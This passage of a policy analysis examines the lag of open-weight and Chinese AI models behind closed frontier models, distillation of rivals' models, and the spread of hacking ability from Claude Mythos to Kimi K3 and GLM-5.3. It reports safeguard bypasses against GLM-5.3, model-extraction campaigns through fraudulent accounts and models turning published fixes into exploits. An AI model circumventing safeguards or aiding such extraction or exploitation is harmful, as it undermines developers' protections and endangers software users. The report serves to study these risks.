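The halving is less certain than it sounds because it depends on three eras whose boundaries the authors drew afterwards, and on their choice of the first model in each. They start the agent era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on their own benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era started with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time would have fallen by about 30% between the last two eras, rather than by half.

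The time open models take to match the first model of an era also differs from their distance to the frontier, because the leaders keep releasing new models in the meantime. In the reasoning era, the leaders released a new model every 120 days on average, so about two came out during the 8.5 months that open models needed to catch up. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days, so about three came out during the 4.8 months that open models needed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after K2.6 had passed Opus 4.5. Open models may have become faster at reaching a given milestone while the frontier also advanced faster, which would reconcile Cloutier and colleagues' findings with the growing lag on private tests.

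The authors are also cautious about what their scores mean. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, beats Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their own work.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured K3's lag on two indexes using the same method. K3's score usually falls between those of two successive American models, so the paper gives the lag as a range, counted from the release of each. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and, based on a preliminary score, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's later score for K3 was higher but still fell between those of the same two OpenAI models, so the range did not change.

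The two indexes reward different skills. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, where it remained behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

The choice of index matters even more for predictions. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's. Jamie Dborin, who works at a company that runs open models, used Artificial Analysis scores to make the bolder forecast in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*.

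In October the forecast looked plausible. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. He wrote that no other model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the frontier.

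By 3 December, the day Dborin had named, the frontier had advanced again. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a version of the Artificial Analysis scores designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on it, and K3.1 Pro, still the best open model, had 337. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before 3 December, so the best open model was about three months behind.

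Even this figure depends on the date chosen. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. The lag is 52 days if counted to the day customers could first use K3.1 Pro, and 64 days if counted to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The lag then grew by a day every day, because nobody released a better open model. Since the lag is shortest when an open model is released and grows until a better one comes out, an average over every day, such as Epoch AI's, will tend to be longer than the lag on a release date.

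Raschka's earlier figures, all measured on release, do not show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. Amazon can buy chips that the United States will not let Moonshot import, so access to hardware does not explain the whole lag.

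The three-month figure comes from an index made mostly of public tests. If such tests still understate the gap by about half, as they did in the spring, K3.1 Pro was closer to six months behind in December. Nobody has yet published a comparison on private tests that would settle the size of the gap.

### Models held back before release

All of these measurements run from one public release to another, so they miss any time for which developers hold their models back:

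true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose an open model is released four months after the closed model it matches. If the leader had its model for three and a half months before releasing it, and the follower had its own for one month, the true lag was six and a half months.

Laboratories can take months to release a model after training it. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos by 24 February. Developers that trail the leading laboratories also delay releases, usually by an unknown amount, but scaling01 suggests that American laboratories test for safety more thoroughly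 than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the lag.

This bias affects the length of the lag more than its trend. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, so they cannot explain why open models now match the first model of an era sooner. If anything, the fall in the delay from 218 days to 114 would have made the measured lag grow. But these comparisons leave out models that developers never release, and correcting for delay cannot account for them.

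### A short lag and a lasting lead

The better estimates of the lag in 2026 are mostly between four and nine months, and the lower ones come from public tests and generous rules. It is still uncertain whether the lag has grown or shrunk since R1. Private tests suggest that it has grown, while the Artificial Analysis scores and the comparison by eras suggest that followers have become faster. Neither trend has been strong enough for the leaders to pull far ahead or for open models to take and keep the lead.

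Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. As with R1, followers keep reaching the leader's earlier levels without overtaking it, and a constant six-month lag could last indefinitely.

The record is therefore good evidence that followers can reach any published level of ability within about a year, but it is not evidence that the lead is disappearing.

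The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. The gap in points is the lag multiplied by the speed of progress, so a six-month lag is worth 7 points at 14 points a year and would be worth 14 at 28 points a year. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in frontier progress to April 2024, so a follower six months behind today is almost twice as far behind in ability as one six months behind in 2023. If automated research speeds up progress again, as Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks expect, followers could fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same.

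## Distillation: training on a rival's outputs

A follower can also buy access to a stronger model, collect its answers and train its own model on them, which is what most people now mean by distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies wrote that Chinese AI companies had built their development around this practice, and the Chinese government called the charge groundless. If the agencies are right, the short lags since 2023 are a poor guide to how quickly anyone could catch up with a leader that kept its model private.

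### From probabilities to text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described "knowledge distillation" in 2015 as a way for one model, the student, to learn from another, the teacher. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token it knows, often 100,000 or more. In the 2015 method the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities, and training adjusts the student to reduce

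loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over every token. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives 60% to "mat", 25% to "sofa", 10% to "floor" and 5% to everything else. From this one example the student learns that "sofa" is a good alternative, "floor" a weaker one and "equation" a bad one.

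An ordinary paid service does not hand over all these numbers. The customer sends a prompt and gets text back, which in this case would continue with "mat" six times out of ten. The follower can only train its model to predict the words it received:

loss = −log p_student(token the teacher wrote)

The student would learn the same thing from the second formula as from the first if the results were averaged over endless repetitions of the same prompt. But each answer reveals one choice instead of 100,000 probabilities, and the follower pays for every answer.

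For this reason the researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data. He thinks such data may be researchers' most useful tool for improving models day to day. Most of its uses are mundane, such as having a strong model clean up existing text. A follower can also train on the stronger model's worked solutions, or use that model to grade its own model or write new practice problems.

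Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the American companies' terms of service forbid. Hiding a model's chain of thought makes copying harder, because the customer gets the answer without the reasoning. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing customers the full reasoning of its Gemini models.

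### What smaller models kept of R1's ability

DeepSeek ran an open test of distillation with R1 as the teacher. It took several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models and fine-tuned them on the 800,000 examples it had compiled for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI sets out the scores by size:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
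| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student did nearly as well as R1 in mathematics with about one-twentieth of R1's total parameters. The smallest scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, and its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The same model scored 83.9% on the easier MATH problems, so a developer that published only that result would make the loss in performance look very small.

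Copying R1's reasoning took little data or computing. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on that text once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, roughly a four-thousandth of V3's final training run. A treaty that required states to declare runs above 10^25 operations would not cover this step, which is about 13,000 times smaller. But the student started from a capable base model, which Alibaba had already produced in a much larger training run.

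### Accusations and replies in 2026

Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, published figures the same month. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on interpreting images. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000, less than 1% of the total, and used Claude to grade answers, write out reasoning step by step, and produce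 replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also argued that Chinese models' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American ones, and so did not show that export controls on chips had failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls and competes with all three companies. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

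On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. It did so in a memorandum to federal agencies, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The office promised to help companies defend themselves. It also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026). Other agencies made a stronger claim in September.

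*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a reply published in May by Fudan University in China, accuses the United States of a double standard, since researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained two well-known models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on text from OpenAI's models. It also recalls that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Its third example is the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. This example is weaker because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, so the company had no need to harvest answers from a closed service.

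In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to people connected with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, at an average of about 640,000 a day.

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 and linked this to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record.

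Xia's reply is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 first came out in early June, a few days before the restrictions of 12 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026), so Moonshot could have collected some answers then. Fifteen days is far too short to build a whole model, but it may be long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one. This only makes the accusation possible. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) objected that Kratsios had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

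The strongest official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. The agencies inferred, mainly from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

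China answered the next day. The Foreign Ministry credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and four of the named companies did not immediately respond. The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It rejected the accusations as groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Most of the reply defended distillation in general and did not address whether these companies had used false accounts.

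Later that month Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers, the largest of them Alibaba's, according to the radio station WDEZ. It now attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, almost seven times the February figure. The two counts may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

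### The agencies' list and R1's release date

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both by 20 January 2025, and only two of the 12 models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had certainly come out by then. Claude 3.7 followed in February, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in April, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so these three also came after the period the agencies gave.

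So DeepSeek could not have used eight of the ten models for the original R1. The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI product. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025.

The agencies may have been counting later versions under the same names. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 for the rest of the year. This would explain most of the mismatch, but it would also mean that the list is mainly evidence about those updates. The list does little to explain why R1 nearly matched o1 in January 2025, and it omits o1, whose reasoning OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying.

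The same problem weakens the agencies' argument about cost. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. But that figure covers the December 2024 version of V3, for which DeepSeek could have used only the two or three oldest models on the list. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models in 2024, and the agencies may have evidence they did not publish. However, the published list cannot support the claim that distillation was at the core of R1.

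### How much distillation helps

Lambert, writing in February, thought distillation gave Chinese developers a real but not crucial advantage. Its value varies greatly by skill. A company with no training system of its own for a skill can improve very quickly by copying a model that has that skill, while for mathematics there are now plenty of good models to copy. Researchers have also often found that training on a particular model's answers makes the new model worse. He doubted that the benefit would be easy to measure in months.

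Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens from the February campaigns, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, was trained on about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. So the two companies could have collected enough text to improve their models noticeably.

He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens on his own assumption, close to the 4 billion enough to distil R1. A better reason to discount them is that DeepSeek spread them over several unrelated purposes, including grading and politically sensitive questions.

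Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The estimates from the R1 experiment vary widely by test. To match the distilled students without distillation, a developer would need several times more compute on GPQA but at least hundreds of times more on MATH. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of several reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 in only 56% of comparisons between the two.

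Epoch AI's analyst tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A fourfold reduction would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half times. The leaders can also distil their own models, including unreleased ones, so the net benefit to followers may be smaller.

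A saving in compute can be turned into time. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, then a company that saves a factor of k by distilling avoids a wait of

log k ÷ log 4 years

Saving a factor of two is then worth six months, and a factor of three about nine and a half. That is large compared with a lag of four to nine months, and Chinese developers might be about twice as far behind without American models to learn from. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that the saving applies to all of a model's training and that a company cut off from American models would find no replacement. Such a company could distil other open models or pay experts to write worked solutions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that distillation is not a crucial factor, and nobody has run the experiment that would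 show which is right.

The timing of China's catch-up gives some support to Lambert. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, compares the US and China on Epoch AI's index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", near the end of the period when the gap was closing, and the gap widened while the campaigns continued. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened more without the later campaigns. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

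Distillation may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI notes that distilled models are more likely to do well on a few chosen tests but worse in general, especially at recalling facts. That would help explain why open models trail further behind on private tests than on public ones.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a stronger conclusion in September, saying that the Chinese distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. But a student model can overtake its teacher if its maker adds good data and training of its own. Lambert's example is Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because, he thinks, Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that Chinese models will pass American ones this way.

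### Why reinforcement learning is hard to copy

The main limit on distillation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. R1-Zero, for example, generated 16 answers to each question during training. Answers from Claude or GPT-5 cannot simply replace these, because the training is meant to find which of the model's own approaches lead to success.

A student model trained only on its teacher's good solutions rarely encounters the mistakes it tends to make itself, so it gets little practice in recovering from them. Training by trial and error provides that practice. This matters most on long tasks. A model that goes wrong on 2% of steps and never recovers will complete a 100-step task only about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If it learns to correct three-quarters of its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 61%. The skills that Anthropic says MiniMax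 and Moonshot were after, such as programming with software tools, involve many long tasks.

Lambert says most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at practice tasks, which the follower has to do with its own model. The follower therefore needs chips, practice tasks and engineers who can run the process at scale. Based on published research, he thinks Chinese developers are excellent at this engineering despite their shortage of chips. A model's answers also do not reveal how to design a more efficient network, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek has made some of its best-known advances in this kind of design.

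Distillation can still make reinforcement learning easier to start. A few worked solutions from a stronger model may be enough to help a model succeed for the first time on questions it always fails. The stronger model can also write new tasks, or grade answers that a simple program cannot check. These methods save time but are not essential, since R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples.

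### When the leader closes access

Distillation requires querying the rival's model, so MiniMax could not start distilling a new Claude model until Anthropic released it. According to Anthropic, when it released one during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A leader that keeps selling access can make copying harder. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some kinds of customers more carefully and shares what it learns with other companies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers to make the data they collect less useful. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely this way, because blocked users can come back through other accounts and resellers. A company could instead offer its best models only inside its own products,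 but he did not expect a leading developer to stop selling direct access.

By November 2026 tighter safeguards seemed to be having some effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. A source familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had turned to the latest Google and Meta models instead. Another source partly blamed the same safeguards for the delay of Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November.

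If the sources are right, losing distillation was enough to delay a major release, but the delays have other possible causes. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence for data centres abroad to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power, and Moonshot rents its training capacity abroad. The sources expected that if Moonshot lost that capacity altogether, the time between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more, which is a longer delay than anyone attributed to the safeguards.

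Moonshot's move to Google and Meta also shows why one company acting alone cannot stop followers from catching up through distillation. As long as several developers near the frontier sell access to their models, a follower that loses access to the best model can use the next best. A government that trained a model in secret would not sell access to it, so its rivals could distil only the weaker models still on the market.

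## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3: catching up in hacking ability

OpenAI's lead in competition mathematics gave it no power over DeepSeek, but a government could use a lead in hacking to spy on a rival or, as Aschenbrenner imagines, to shut down the rival's military. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public because it was so good at hacking. Competitors could neither download the model nor buy its answers to train on, so this case is a better guide than R1 to how long a lead lasts when the leader withholds its model.

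### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. They write that Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability before long. The company therefore gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to find flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

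On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The government soon relaxed the order, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

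Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Mythos Preview and 37 days after Fable 5. Only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed above it in Artificial Analysis's ranking. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China's lag had shrunk from six to eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks". TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published K3's weights.

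### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reached different conclusions about these two skills.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same spring, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, a view Epoch AI attributed partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

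The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. But Glasswing gave its members up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder than before. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

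By restricting the model, Anthropic therefore limited people's ability to exploit flaws more than their ability to find them. People with older models could already find many flaws, but they could rarely turn them into exploits that took control of a computer.

### K3 on the British and American tests

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after K3's launch. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI found K3 "significantly below" the best American models on both of their main tests.

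One of these was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to demonstrate 16 abilities, ranked by level. The lower ones include crashing V8, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The score is the average share of the 16 abilities that the model demonstrates per flaw.

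*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, or about five rungs, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, or about twelve. K3 did not reach the top rung on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on an average of 20.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten.

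At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). But in a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed. The simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal had been deliberately built in. The institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

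The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public could use those models only with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap in how much help an ordinary criminal could get from each model was therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

Another test, by the security company Irregular, is more favourable to K3. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and the best closed models began to do so in early 2026, so K3 was at most about half a year behind. But K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve looking for new flaws in real systems.

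### Why K3 looked close on general tests

Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the download page for a Chinese model released a month after K3, compares all these models on the same benchmarks:

| Test | Subject | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Toolathlon Verified | Using software tools | 76.5% | 73.0% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
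| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5% | 66.9% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| CyberGym | Crashing a program through a known flaw | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into an attack | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes Claude's two hacking scores to Mythos 5. That seems likelier, since Fable 5's safeguards would probably have lowered them.

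K3 matched the American models on everyday computer work and came close even on CyberGym, a hacking test. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly exhausted as a test, because some of its tasks are described too vaguely to solve and the best models already score about as high as they can. ExploitBench still left room for a better model to score higher.

Small errors also add up over a long attack. If every step of "The Last Ones" were equally hard, a model that succeeded at 93% of steps would finish all 32 about one time in ten (0.93^32 ≈ 0.10), while one that succeeded at 98.5% would finish about six times in ten (0.985^32 ≈ 0.62). Two models that look almost equal on short tasks can therefore differ greatly in how often they complete a whole operation. This fits Irregular's view that K3 lacked reliability over long operations more than it lacked basic knowledge of hacking.

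Distillation may also have contributed, as The Decoder suggested. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, as the White House alleged, it would have copied general skills more easily than hacking skills, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some hacking-related requests to a weaker model.

Followers are sometimes less far behind in hacking than in general ability. In July CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, with older American models and found it about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

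Both institutes found GLM-5.2 comparable to American models from February 2026 or earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. K3, the first major Chinese model on which this could be tested, had not repeated it.

### GLM-5.3 closes half the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 29 days after K3. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, halfway between K3's score and the American average. GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model, had scored 24.4%, so Z.ai had more than doubled the score in two months through further training alone. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected.

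This makes it unlikely that K3 scored low because of a basic limit on what Chinese developers could do. Moonshot may have put less effort into training it for hacking.

Z.ai also copied part of Anthropic's approach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

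In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques all failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

In October, Epoch AI was more cautious about how closely GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. By Raschka's count, the lag on general tests was shorter, at about three months in early December.

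The two accounts are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of tasks as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often. eWeek reports that in one timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

A full match could take much longer. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models usually trail the trend by four to seven months. If both gaps held, an open model would equal Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. The estimate is rough because Mythos Preview's lead over the trend could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months, and because GLM-5.3 improved very quickly.

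### What defenders did with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good. Glasswing's members used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable software organisations disclosed about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of that increase came from extra money and effort. Z.ai has since listed 2,436 flaws it found in open-source software.

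Once a flaw is repaired, even the best later models can't exploit it, so defenders keep this benefit after the lead is gone. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers until others do.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out from these fixes which flaws they repaired, then built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords.

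A company that can repair its software and update every copy within days could make good use of a four-month head start. But a factory or power station that updates its equipment every few years would still be exposed when the open model was released, and by then attackers could use the published fixes to find the flaws.

Large numbers of repairs continued into the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that strained the specialists who respond to security emergencies. He took the strain partly as a sign that the system was working, since people were finding and patching the flaws. For the same reason, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. Attackers were using open models too. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government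 that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios.

### Washington's response

The June order against Anthropic, the leader, restricted foreigners' access to its models. Within two weeks, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made such restrictions pointless. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

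Uren was too early about the hardest part of an attack, since K3 still could not reach the top level of ExploitBench a month later. GLM-5.3 then made his argument much stronger. Restricting Mythos Preview delayed the spread of this hacking ability but could not have kept it rare for long.

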